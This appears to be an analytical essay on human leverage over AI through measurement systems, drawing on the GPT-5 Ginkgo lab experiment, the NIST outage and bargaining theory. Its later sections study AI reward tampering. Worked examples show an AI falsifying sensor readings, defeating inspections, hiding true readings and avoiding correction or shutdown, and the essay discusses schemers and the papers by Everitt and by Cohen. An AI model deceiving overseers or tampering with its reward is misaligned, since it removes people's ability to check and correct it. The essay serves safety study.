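Robots already do much of the routine work in some laboratories. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 model, then about six months old, had directed experiments in Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. The aim was to lower the cost of making protein without growing living cells. In this method, technicians break open bacteria to extract a mixture called lysate, which contains the machinery that builds proteins, and add DNA, energy sources and salts. Dozens of ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to predict.

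GPT-5 chose the recipes. Robots mixed them in plastic plates with 384 tiny wells and kept them warm, usually for 20 hours. The test protein is fluorescent, so the robots then measured how brightly each well glowed. Software sent the results back to GPT-5, which designed the next round. Each plate tested 78 recipes four times. In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates and produced almost 150,000 data points (Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*).

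The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 that another research group had recently reported, and yielded 27% more protein per liter. The $422 covers ingredients but not robots or wages. People ran these reactions by hand in small tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. The same recipe yielded less than a tenth as much protein in the robots' plates. Smith and colleagues compared their results with the other group's published figures, so part of the difference may come from the two laboratories' methods.

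It is also hard to tell how much of the search's clear success was due to GPT-5 and how much to the staff. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, just after Ginkgo's scientists had switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate, and the researchers had given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the rival group's paper. The researchers credit the improvement to all these changes together.

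Smith and colleagues write that people mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies. This is a fair description of the work beside the robots, but the paper's list of contributions includes much other work. Forty-six of the paper's 52 authors worked at Ginkgo. Eight people made batches of lysate, seven built the DNA template, and five mixed stock solutions. Another eight loaded and unloaded the machines and did the manual experiments, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Some people did more than one of these jobs. Others wrote all the instructions the robots followed, and an outside company produced the DNA in bulk.

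Calibration also depended on people. A plate reader measures brightness, not grams of protein, so Ginkgo's staff purified some of the protein and prepared samples at 15 known concentrations, which the robots added to every plate for comparison. Without those samples, GPT-5 could not have converted the brightness readings into amounts of protein.

The staff also dealt with problems that the robots couldn't fix. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that results from supposedly identical wells varied widely, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average on some plates. The scientists diluted some solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, changed others that were forming solids, and tested the new versions by hand. The typical spread then fell to 17%. GPT-5 also suggested more than 20 new ingredients. Staff bought the ones they could find, but left out most of the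 enzymes because no company sold them.

The researchers found fundamental flaws in GPT-5's designs for only two of the 480 plates in the six main rounds. In one, an error in converting units left only glucose and ribose in every test well. In the other, GPT-5 tried to fit more liquid into each reaction than the experiment allowed, and staff changed the software check so that it couldn't happen again.

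If everyone had walked out, the laboratory would have finished the plates already loaded and then stopped. At the project's average of about three plates a day, even a large stock of supplies would not have lasted long, though nobody tested this. The list of contributions includes no robot repairs, so we can't tell from it how often the robots broke down. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people had to improve the procedures and handle the ingredients, and that the main results concern a single protein. When Ginkgo tried one of the recipes on 12 other proteins, a sensitive test detected nine of them.

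### Why computers need a common clock

Computers in different places need synchronized clocks to record the order of events correctly. Suppose a bank's computer in Chicago timestamps a withdrawal at exactly noon, and another in New York timestamps a deposit at two milliseconds past noon. If the New York clock is five milliseconds fast, the deposit came first. The same problem affects anyone who combines readings from several sensors or uses logs from several machines to reconstruct what an AI did. Satellite navigation needs much better timing, because radio signals travel about 300 meters in a microsecond (a millionth of a second).

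Most computers get the time by asking a server over the internet. The computer notes when it sends its request (t₁) and when the reply arrives (t₄), and the server notes when it receives the request (t₂) and when it replies (t₃). The computer then estimates how far its clock is behind as

((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) / 2.

The estimate assumes that the request and the reply take equally long. If the request takes 12 milliseconds and the reply takes 10, the estimate is wrong by one millisecond, however good the server's clock is.

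The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs many of these servers in the United States. It calculates the country's official time by averaging more than a dozen atomic clocks at its campus in Boulder, Colorado, so it needs both the clocks and working equipment to compare them. The official time is normally accurate to within nanoseconds, or billionths of a second.

### The power failure at Boulder

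On December 17, 2025, high winds damaged power lines around Boulder, and utilities shut off others to prevent wildfires. NIST's Boulder campus lost power at about 22:23 UTC, according to Tom's Hardware's *NIST warns of potential inaccuracies on Boulder time servers after power failure*. A backup generator ran the clock laboratory for two days and then failed, leaving it with only battery power for about two hours.

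The batteries powered all the clocks and most of the measuring equipment. Staff on campus started a reserve diesel generator, switched the laboratory to it, and stabilized the temperature around the most sensitive clocks, as NIST's Jeff Sherman (2025) explains in *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale*. Sherman also had to decide whether to keep the internet servers running. A server that sends the wrong time can do more harm than one that sends nothing, since a computer that gets no answer can ask another server. Once some of the monitoring was restored, it showed an error of no more than about five microseconds, and Sherman left the servers on.

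A NIST spokesperson later told reporters that official time had fallen 4.8 microseconds behind (Michigan Public, 2025). This error was thousands of times larger than normal, but about 200 times smaller than the usual millisecond of error over the internet, so people who got their time that way were unaffected. Scientific laboratories and telecommunications companies can need accuracy to within nanoseconds, and many of them compare their clocks with NIST's using GPS satellites as a reference. That service switched without interruption to NIST's clocks at Fort Collins, also in Colorado, but some customers who received time over direct fiber-optic cables were affected. Staff used a second clock system at Boulder to bring official time back to within a few nanoseconds on December 21, four days after the power failed, according to NIST's *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site* (2025).

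Many other users had never depended on Boulder. GPS takes its time from the US Naval Observatory, and for many computer networks it matters more that their clocks agree with each other than that they match official time, as the RNT Foundation's *NIST Loses Time* points out. A data center training an AI could tolerate all its clocks being five microseconds slow, as long as they were all slow by the same amount.

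Atomic clocks also drift very little when nobody adjusts them. A good commercial cesium clock is accurate to about five parts in ten trillion, so it gains or loses at most about 43 nanoseconds a day. At that rate, it would take more than 60 years to drift by a millisecond. Its parts would wear out long before then, and without electricity or cooling it could fail in hours or days.

### Speed of decay, substitutes and robots

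| System | If the staff stopped work | Available substitutes | Work that robots could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather balloons | No new soundings within about 12 hours, and somewhat worse forecasts soon after | Satellites, aircraft and private balloons | Routine launches, but not yet most repairs |
| Ginkgo's laboratory | No new experiments once the loaded supplies ran out, probably within days | Other laboratories, or people working by hand | Loading and unloading, and perhaps mixing stock solutions |
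| Official US time | Little change while power and cooling lasted | Other NIST sites, GPS and clocks in other countries | Switching between power supplies, but not yet most repairs |

The laboratory would stop producing data within days, but its earlier results would remain useful. A recipe that worked in January will probably still work in June, as long as someone can make the same ingredients, whereas a wind reading from January is nearly useless for forecasting June's weather. An AI that directs experiments could therefore wait out a short interruption more easily than a storm forecaster could, even though the forecaster would still receive some data.

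Substitutes can also be less independent than they look. The Weather Service belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which also operates many of the satellites that fill in for missing balloons, so a single budget decision could weaken both the balloon network and its backup. European satellites provide some protection, and satellite operators have plans to cover for one another. NIST's other sites helped in 2025 because they were far enough from Boulder to keep their electricity, but they would not help if Congress closed the agency.

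Robots could probably take over most of the hours that people now spend on these systems, since tasks such as launching a balloon or loading a plate are repetitive and machines already do some of them. The remaining hours include much of the work that matters most when something goes wrong, such as finding out why identical wells give different results or getting a site running again after equipment breaks. Counting the hours of human labor would therefore understate the dependence, because a laboratory that needed a technician for only one hour a month could still stop for good if nobody came.

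## When being needed gives people power

A technician whose absence would close a laboratory seems to have power over whoever relies on it. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. In his account, B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of switching. The technician's power therefore depends on how badly the users want the results and who else could do the job.

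Emerson illustrated this with children. Two children who have only each other to play with depend on each other equally, so they take turns. Then a third child moves in nearby and befriends the first but not the second. The second child is as good a playmate as before, but the first now has an alternative, and Emerson predicted that the first would slowly come to dominate. He concluded that calling someone powerful means little without saying over whom.

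The theory also explains why vital work can bring little power. Emerson thought baseball teams value a pitcher above a center fielder because good pitchers are harder to find, not because pitching matters more.

Emerson's equation is more a definition than a law of nature. He left open how the two quantities combine, and his experiments tested conformity in groups, not strikes or wages. People conformed more when they badly wanted to belong, and less when other groups would accept them. But the theory predicts that lopsided relationships rarely last. The weaker party can learn to want less, find another supplier, win the stronger party's regard or team up with others in the same position. An AI that depended heavily on technicians could try the first two by improving its analysis so that it needed fewer experiments and by using robots as another source of labor, while the technicians could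 form a union.

### What it takes to make a threat work

Emerson defined power as the resistance that one party could overcome if it tried. Leverage, however, requires an actual threat, and most people who supply an AI with readings would struggle to make an effective one.

Their first problem is that other instruments can substitute for the ones they run. If only the balloon crews went on strike, the AIFS would probably lose less than the six hours of forecast skill it lost without any conventional instruments.

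To have power, the suppliers must also be able to stop supplying readings. US law forbids federal employees, including the Weather Service's balloon crews, to strike. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who went on strike anyway. Readings are harder to withhold than coal or electricity, because a copy is as good as the original. To keep a reading from one AI, the reading's owner has to keep it from everyone who might pass it on. A balloon crew could hardly cut off Google's forecasting model while still helping the Weather Service warn people about tornadoes.

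Suppliers who can replace one another have power only if they act together. If ten laboratories can run the same experiment and nine refuse, the AI still gets its result from the tenth. That laboratory can charge extra, which tempts every laboratory to run the experiment.

Suppliers must also be able to bear the consequences of refusing. Strikers lose their wages at once, while an AI with a good archive might be able to wait for months. Bystanders may suffer too, which makes the threat harder to believe. An AI might reasonably doubt that meteorologists would leave a coast without hurricane warnings to win a dispute with it. A short strike could make the threat more believable, and so could a contract under which the data stops automatically if the AI's operator breaks certain rules.

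### Dividing 100

Suppose an AI-run company and the technicians who operate its instruments produce 100 a year together. Without the technicians, the company could still make 60 from archived data and cruder sensors. Without the company, the technicians could earn 10 elsewhere. Cooperation therefore creates a surplus of 100 − 60 − 10 = 30. If the two sides split the surplus equally, the company gets 60 + 15 = 75 and the technicians get 10 + 15 = 25.

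In general, if the company's fallback is F and the technicians' is T, the company gets (100 + F − T) / 2. Each side gains half a unit for every unit it adds to its own fallback.

| Situation | Company's fallback | Technicians' fallback | Company gets | Technicians get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| Technicians find better jobs elsewhere | 60 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| Company has a mediocre substitute | 75 | 10 | 82.5 | 17.5 |
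| Company has a good substitute | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |

In the last row, the company has bought a network of robotic instruments that would let it make 90 alone. There is no surplus left to split, so the technicians get only what they could earn elsewhere. The company gains 15 a year even if it keeps the technicians and never switches the robots on. At a discount rate of 5%, 15 a year forever is worth 15 / 0.05 = 300 today, so the company should be willing to pay up to 300 for the network. (If the network wore out after 20 years, it would be worth about 187.)

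Leverage therefore gives the other side a financial reason to remove it. If the network costs 200, the company gains 100 overall and the technicians lose 300, although the two sides together still produce only 100 a year.

The technicians could try to prevent this by asking for less. At 5%, spending 200 on a network is equivalent to paying 10 a year, so owning it would leave the company with 90 − 10 = 80. If the technicians accept 20, the company also keeps 80 and gains nothing by building. If cheaper robots cut the network's cost to 100, the technicians can keep only 15, so they lose leverage before anyone builds the network. Either deal works only if the company trusts them not to demand 25 again next year.

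The figures depend on how the two sides bargain. In another common model, they divide the whole 100 equally unless one of them would do better by leaving. The company can make 60 alone, so it takes 60 and the technicians get 40. With a fallback of 90, it takes 90, so the network is worth 30 a year, or 600 today. Under this rule, a fallback of 40 would not help the company, because nobody would believe a threat to give up 50 to get 40.

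### Hold-up and buying the supplier

Economists call a closely related problem hold-up. Before a company trains a forecasting model, it can choose among several suppliers of data. Afterward, switching is expensive because the model has learned the peculiarities of one supplier's data, so that supplier can demand a higher price. ECMWF had to fine-tune the AIFS when its own analyses improved, so switching to another organization's analyses could be expensive. Technicians face the same danger if they spend two years learning to run an instrument that only one company owns, because they can't use the skill anywhere else.

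A company can protect itself by signing a long contract, finding a second supplier, or buying the supplier, which economists call vertical integration. The standard example is General Motors, which in 1926 took full ownership of Fisher Body, the maker of its car bodies. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian argued in 1978 that Fisher had been exploiting GM's dependence. Ronald Coase replied in 2000 that no such exploitation, or hold-up, had taken place, and that GM had already owned 60% of Fisher since 1919. The theory of hold-up doesn't depend on this case, but avoiding hold-up may be a less common reason for buying suppliers than textbooks suggest.

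Buying a supplier also doesn't secure its staff. A company that acquired Ginkgo's laboratory would own the robots, but the people who work out why identical wells give different results could still resign. The buyer would no longer depend on the previous owner, but it would still depend on these workers unless it could automate their work or draw on a large supply of other trained people. An AI could reach these conclusions without any hostility toward technicians, by making the same calculations as a human manager.

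### Coal miners and oil workers

Timothy Mitchell (2009) writes in *Carbon democracy* that by the end of the 19th century, industrial countries ran on coal that traveled from a few mining districts along a small number of railways and canals. Workers at the main junctions could therefore stop the supply. Miners usually worked in pairs underground and made many of their own decisions, and Mitchell attributes their militancy partly to defending this independence. From 1881 to 1905, coal miners in the United States struck about three times as often as the average for major industries. Mitchell argues that the threat of miners, railway workers and dockers together paralyzing a country helped push employers into accepting welfare programs and universal suffrage.

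Oil gave workers fewer such opportunities. Underground pressure drives it to the surface, so producing the same energy takes fewer people, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace railway crews. If a strike closes one oilfield, tankers can load somewhere else. Mitchell compares coal's routes to a tree with a single trunk and oil's to an electrical grid, where the flow can go around a blockage. After the Second World War, US planners sent scarce steel to the Persian Gulf for a pipeline that would bring Saudi oil to the Mediterranean. They justified the pipeline partly as a way to weaken Europe's coal miners.

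Oil producers in Pennsylvania built the first pipelines in the 1860s to avoid the wages that teamsters demanded for hauling barrels to the railway by wagon, according to Energy Transition's *How coal and oil impact democracy differently* (2017). Like the company in the example, they paid for a substitute partly to improve their bargaining position.

Weather data travels through both kinds of network. The balloon stations resemble Mitchell's grid, since neighboring stations and satellites can partly make up for a missing one. But the readings then pass through a few assimilation centers, and the staff at one center could do far more damage by stopping work than any balloon crew.

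The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz rejects much of Mitchell's account, according to a review of his book *More and More and More* (Dunlap, 2025). Fressoz says Mitchell compares coal and oil at different stages of their histories and neglects the international coal trade, which was still larger than the oil trade in the 1950s. He thinks "the army, redundancies and foreign coal" defeated the miners. These objections are a serious problem for Mitchell's claim about oil. They are much less of a problem for the general theory of leverage, because foreign coal is a closer substitute for local coal than oil is, and an army can make it very hard to stay on strike.

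Peyman Jafari, a historian of Iran's oil workers, argues in *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) that the country's 1978–79 oil strikes were too large, and too important to the revolution, to fit Mitchell's generalization about oil. Less than 5% of Iranian workers had jobs in the industry, even counting subcontractors' employees. Yet by early January 1979, the month before the monarchy fell, Iran was producing just over a quarter of the oil it needed for its own winter use, and more than half the cars in Tehran and most of the provinces stood idle (Jafari, in *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*).

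Asking whom the power is over, as Emerson does, resolves much of this disagreement. A foreign refinery that lost its Iranian oil could buy from another country, but the Shah, Iran's monarch, could not easily replace the export revenue or the fuel for his army. The flexible network Mitchell describes protected oil buyers much better than it protected a government that relied on one country's wells.

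The Iranian strikes also show that workers' attitudes matter. *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran* (Jafari, 2018) reports that a shortage of skilled labor in the 1970s had made oil workers more confident about striking. But the small group of operators who kept the Abadan refinery's continuous processes running, and who could do the most damage by leaving, were the last to join, partly because they felt responsible for the whole plant. The engineers who keep official time and the forecasters who issue storm warnings may well be similarly reluctant to leave their work.

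### Whose leverage is it?

Iran's oil workers lost the power their strikes had given them. Each workplace had at least one strike committee, but no organization could speak for all the strikers. On December 29, 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the religious opposition, asked the politician Mehdi Bazargan to head a five-man committee to persuade some strikers to produce fuel for Iranian households. By late January, this committee was overseeing almost the whole industry and issuing export permits. After the revolution, Bazargan's provisional government imposed its own managers on the industry. Jafari recounts that repression and the war with Iraq later ended the workers' councils.

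Writers who expect human leverage over AI to make it safer rarely specify which humans would use it, or for what. Ginkgo's technicians could stop the laboratory, but this would put pressure on Ginkgo first and on OpenAI's model only indirectly, and the technicians might settle for a raise. Ginkgo's owners could refuse to work with OpenAI, but they might prefer to hold out for a better price. A government could order both companies to stop, or threaten to do so to get the AI's help with weapons. When a state has leverage, its people don't necessarily have any, particularly if the state gets its revenue from oil and has little need of their taxes.

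Humanity as a whole has the most to withhold, but nobody can bargain on its behalf. In the example, suppose a second group of technicians would do the same work for 10. The company's fallback in talks with the first group rises to 90, as if it had bought the robots. If the two groups form a union, they can again get 25 between them. Emerson called this a coalition and gave Karl Marx's appeal to the workers of the world as an example. A union of everyone who supplies readings to AI systems would have to include rival companies and hostile governments, each of which could gain by secretly continuing to sell.

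### A fight over job figures

People also compete to control measurement, with or without AI. On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to ANI's *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner, citing rigged jobs' numbers*. The bureau routinely revises its estimates because some employers answer its survey late, but these revisions were unusually large. Within hours, President Donald Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and alleged that the numbers were political (Rugaber, 2025, *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner after dismal employment report*). He offered no evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025) reported that economists who had served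 under both parties defended her.

McEntarfer ran an agency that investors and central bankers depend on, but this gave her no leverage over the president. The bureau named an acting head the same day Trump fired her. The firing gave him control over who led the agency, but did not by itself give him control over what it reported. A year later, the Senate voted 51–47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015 (Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

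Replacing a commissioner is easier than restoring trust in the bureau's numbers. Four economists have estimated that the firing cost the US economy $20 billion because businesses became more uncertain about policy and put off investments (Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Trump fired the BLS chief last year over 'rigged' data claims*). The figure deserves caution, because companies had many other reasons to be uncertain that year. The bureau has also lost staff whose expertise will take time to replace (Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*). An AI that relied on the jobs report would have to allow for politicians who dislike the numbers and statisticians who might stop producing them.

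### Keeping people and AI dependent on each other

If leverage tends to disappear, people might try to preserve it by design. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who uses the name A. Nobody describes a future in which a superintelligent AI keeps a small number of people as caretakers, because a solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse might disable its robots along with its computers, and people could still improvise repairs. In return, the AI would provide the caretakers with food, security and comfort, which would give them a strong reason to keep it running. Even this success would be grim, because the AI would limit their numbers and condition them from birth to be content.

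The weakest premise is that the AI would need people at all. In the essay, A. Nobody concedes that it wouldn't, because it could almost certainly build machines to do the same repairs, and people would be at best an additional backup. A. Nobody ends by agreeing with any reader who finds the essay "a little weak".

Even if the AI did need its caretakers, it would need them only after a rare disaster, while they would need it every day. By Emerson's equation, the AI would hold nearly all the power. The arrangement would also make the caretakers a worse backup, because a disaster that disabled the AI would cut off their food and heating just when it needed them. A commenter on the essay adds that people whom an AI has trained to be obedient and content may no longer be good at improvising.

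The same commenter suggests a better version, "strategic coupling", in which people deliberately design the two sides' systems so that a catastrophic failure of either makes the other less likely to survive. An attack would then also hurt the attacker. Because the dependence is designed, people don't have to be naturally better than machines at anything. A measurement network could work this way if, for example, its instruments needed regular authorization from human operators who had their own supplies of food and power.

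The commenter was answering A. Nobody's objection that a superintelligent AI would regard trusting people as a liability. Coupling relies on a shared interest in survival instead of trust, but the bargaining example suggests that the AI would still want to escape it. The more a designed dependence disadvantaged the AI, the harder it would try to escape. The companies that sell its services would have the same incentive, since their customers don't want a product that stops whenever the operators object. Someone would have to continually prevent both the AI and its owners from building substitutes. Anyone able to do that would already have a great deal of control over the AI, whether or not it needed their instruments.

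## Three reasons an AI might have to control a measuring system

An AI that wanted to stop depending on human-run instruments could build substitutes, but it could also take over the instruments that already exist. What it did with them would depend on why it wanted them. It might want to see the world accurately, to receive a good score, or to stop people from learning something that would make them intervene. (To say that an AI wants or values something means here only that it chooses actions it expects to bring about more of that thing.)

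Suppose an AI runs the refrigeration in a vaccine cold store, where a wall thermometer feeds a display. If the AI wants to know the temperature, it will protect the thermometer, and may order a calibration, install a spare and lock the cabinet. If it wants a good score, and the score comes from the display, it can tape an ice pack to the thermometer. If it wants to keep the manager from replacing it, it has a reason to show the manager a false reading and keep a true one for itself. Spoiled vaccines would expose the deception, so it needs to know how close they are to spoiling.

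### The cold store in numbers

Suppose that honest work keeps the store cold 80% of the time, and that an accurate thermometer shows a cold store equally often. With the ice pack in place, the display shows a cold store 95% of the time, but the AI loses the reading it needs to run the refrigeration well, and the store is really cold only 50% of the time. If success is worth 10 points, an AI that values the true temperature can expect 8 points from honest work and 5 from tampering, so it has no reason to use the ice pack, whereas an AI that values the reading can expect 8 points from honest work and 9.5 from tampering.

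Now suppose the manager sometimes checks the store with a separate thermometer, and the AI scores minus 10 if the manager catches it tampering. If the chance of this is p, tampering is worth

9.5(1 − p) − 10p = 9.5 − 19.5p.

This falls below 8 once p passes 1.5 / 19.5, or about 7.7%. Fairly rare inspections are enough, because the AI gains only 1.5 points from the ice pack and can lose almost 20 if inspected. The second thermometer restrains the AI because the manager acts on its readings, and the manager doesn't have to withhold anything from the AI.

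Inspections also give an AI that wants a high reading a reason to take control of any other instrument that could reveal its tampering. At a detection rate of 10%, tampering is worth 7.55 points, so the AI does not tamper. If it could also falsify the manager's thermometer, tampering would be worth 9.5 points again.

A hidden thermometer of its own would help the AI even more. The AI could then keep the store cold 80% of the time and use the ice pack only when the store was warm. At those times honesty earns nothing and the ice pack earns 9.5 − 19.5p, so tampering earns more than honesty as long as the detection rate, p, is below about 49%.

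| With no inspections | Honest work | Ice pack all the time | Ice pack only when warm, with a hidden thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store is cold | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Display shows a cold store | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| Points if the AI values the temperature | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Points if it values the display | 8 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Points if it values both equally | 8 | 7.25 | 8.95 |

The bottom row describes an AI that gets 5 points for a cold store and 5 for a good display. It stays honest if tampering would leave it without accurate readings, and tampers if it has a separate copy of them. More generally, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that when an AI and its scorer share a sensor, the AI's own need for information discourages it from corrupting the sensor, and that separate sensors remove this restraint. Engineers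 usually have good reasons to install independent instruments, but an AI that can read them loses this reason not to tamper.

Finally, an AI might care about neither the temperature nor the display and only want to avoid being shut down. Suppose the manager replaces it whenever the display shows a warm store or an inspection exposes a false reading. Once the store is warm, an honest display guarantees replacement, so faking the display improves the AI's chance of staying in use at any detection rate below 100%. More inspections would do little to change this. The manager could remove the motive by replacing the AI only for false readings, but would then have to keep an honest AI that was bad at its job.

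An AI that wants points and an AI that wants to stay in use can behave identically for a long time. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* proposes an "honest test" to tell them apart. Developers truthfully offer an AI full control of its own training and score inside an isolated container. An AI that cares only about its current score should take the maximum, even if the developers then decide not to use it. An "influence-seeker", which wants above all to keep influencing how the AI behaves in use, should decline. The test fails if the AI doesn't believe the offer. Redwood Research also warns that developers who train away the behavior they notice may end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer (which wants to stay in use for the sake of some further goal), either of which would be harder to notice.

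### Drawing the motives

Everitt and colleagues analyze such motives with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision the agent makes, a diamond for something it is trying to maximize, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

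In the cold store, suppose the AI decides each morning how to treat the thermometer. At noon it sees the reading and sets the cooling power, which affects the afternoon temperature. If its points depend on the true temperature, the path is

thermometer care → reading ⇢ cooling power → temperature → points,

where ⇢ is the dotted arrow. The morning temperature affects both the reading and the afternoon temperature, so the reading is useful to the AI.

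Something can be an instrumental goal for the agent only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its points. Everitt and colleagues also show that if every path from the reading to the points passes through one of the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the reading is to make it more informative about something else. This AI gets no points directly from a false reading. The reading can only change how the AI sets the cooling power, and the AI will set it at least as well with a good reading as with a bad one.

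If the points come from the display, there is also a shorter path:

thermometer care → reading → points.

No later action of the AI stands between the reading and the points, so the result no longer rules out tampering. The same is true if somebody else uses the reading:

thermometer care → reading → manager's decision → who runs the store → temperature → points.

Because of this last path, an AI might fake the display even if it valued only cold vaccines. If it believed that the manager would replace it with a worse system after one warm day, a false reading could lead to colder vaccines over the year. Almost all important instruments have more than one reader. Forecasters, airlines, governments and AI models all use weather balloon data, so an AI that values accurate forecasts may still have reasons to care what other people see.

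A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't prove that the agent has one. An arrow from the reading to the points means only that the reading could affect them. If the scoring program awarded 10 points whatever the display showed, the AI would gain nothing by tampering. The diagram also has to be correct to rule out a goal reliably. Someone who forgot that the manager reads the display would leave out an arrow and wrongly conclude that the AI had no reason to fake the reading.

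An AI that wants more informative readings could also be unsafe. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to find out what the user wants. Similarly, an AI could seize a balloon network to launch more balloons. The readings need to be informative only to the AI, so it could encrypt them to stop anyone else from reading them.

### Two kinds of reward tampering

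In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that increase a number called reward. A program called the reward function usually calculates this number from information about the world. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent could interfere with this process.

Reward function tampering changes the program that computes the reward, or the human feedback that trains that program. The cold-store AI could edit the code so that every temperature earned 10 points. In a 1954 experiment, researchers put electrodes into rats' pleasure centers, and the rats pressed the button that activated the electrodes until they forgot to eat and sleep.

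Input tampering corrupts the information a program receives without changing the program itself. The ice pack is an example, and so is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and stops driving. Measurement tampering, as defined earlier, is mostly input tampering. Neither kind of tampering includes exploiting a badly written rule. If the programmers forgot to penalize freezing and the AI froze the vaccines, the thermometer and the program would both still be working as designed.

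Everitt and colleagues compare ways to prevent reward function tampering in a simple game where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. Walking past the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on two switches, one that reverses the value of rocks and one that reverses the value of diamonds.

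| Design | What the agent maximizes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The reward it will actually receive | Sets the switches so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, then collects both |
| Current function, with foresight | Future events as today's function would score them | Leaves the switches alone, but avoids the user |
| Current function, without foresight | The same, on the assumption that today's function will always guide it | Neither touches the switches nor avoids the user |
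| Learning the user's intention | The reward the user intends, which it has to infer | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

An agent that judges the future by its current reward function gains nothing by flipping a switch to get extra reward, because that function assigns no value to the extra reward. But if the agent foresees that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, it has a reason to avoid the correction. A version without this foresight plans as if no correction could change its behavior, so it has no reason to prevent one. This design adapts an idea that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong developed to make agents indifferent to interruption, so it could help with the shutdown motive as well as the score motive. But an agent that never plans for a correction may end up unable to carry out its new instructions.

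These results hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions and its scores don't depend on later changes to the function. If other people can inspect the function, for example, the agent may have a reason to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. An agent that learns the user's intention has a different weakness, because it needs a rule for inferring what the user wants from what the user says or does. It can't learn this rule from experience, since it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to supply it. If they get the rule wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

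Everitt and colleagues offer two remedies for input tampering. One is to give the reward function the agent's whole history of actions and observations, including when it picked up the ice pack. In principle, such a function could reward only the exact behavior that completes the task. But anyone who knew that behavior in such detail could program it directly and wouldn't need the agent to learn it.

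The other remedy is to score the agent's beliefs. An AI that has taped an ice pack to a thermometer still believes the store is warm, so a reward function based on its beliefs gives it no points. The AI's need for an accurate picture of the world then keeps it from getting a good score by tampering. The hidden thermometer also becomes harmless, because the reward now depends on the true copy. This works only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly, since the agent may otherwise find beliefs that are scored wrongly. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it has done the job.

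All this concerns idealized agents. Everitt and colleagues leave turning the designs into practical algorithms, and testing them, to later work. But they give a good reason to try. Isolating or encrypting the reward process probably won't work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defenses.

### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

Marcus Hutter also co-wrote a more pessimistic paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which argues that an advanced agent has an incentive to take control of the process that delivers its reward. Michael Cohen explains the reasoning in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

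Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera films the box, software reads the number from the image, and the AI receives that number as its reward. The box removes the usual worry that the designers chose a bad goal, so the only remaining concern is how the number gets from the box to the AI.

The AI's reward might depend on the number on the box or on the number the camera records. The designers want the AI to believe the first explanation, but its experience supports both equally well because the two numbers have always matched. Cohen argues that, under six assumptions, this ambiguity leads to disaster.

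Cohen first assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent will think up explanations of its reward at least as well as a person would. For example, an AI that played each of a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times could excel only if it used the early rounds to work out what earned points. He next assumes that the agent will plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes running a test when the information is worth what it gives up to get it. He has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he thinks ordinary progress in the field would produce agents that satisfy it.

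The third assumption is that the agent doesn't dismiss the camera explanation from the start. A chess program might, since "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates chess. But an AI whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers would need to add little to its picture of the world to consider the camera explanation. The fourth assumption is that testing the two explanations takes little effort. The AI could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward would follow the paper, so the AI would abandon the box explanation. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied people, and that no observation can refute this.

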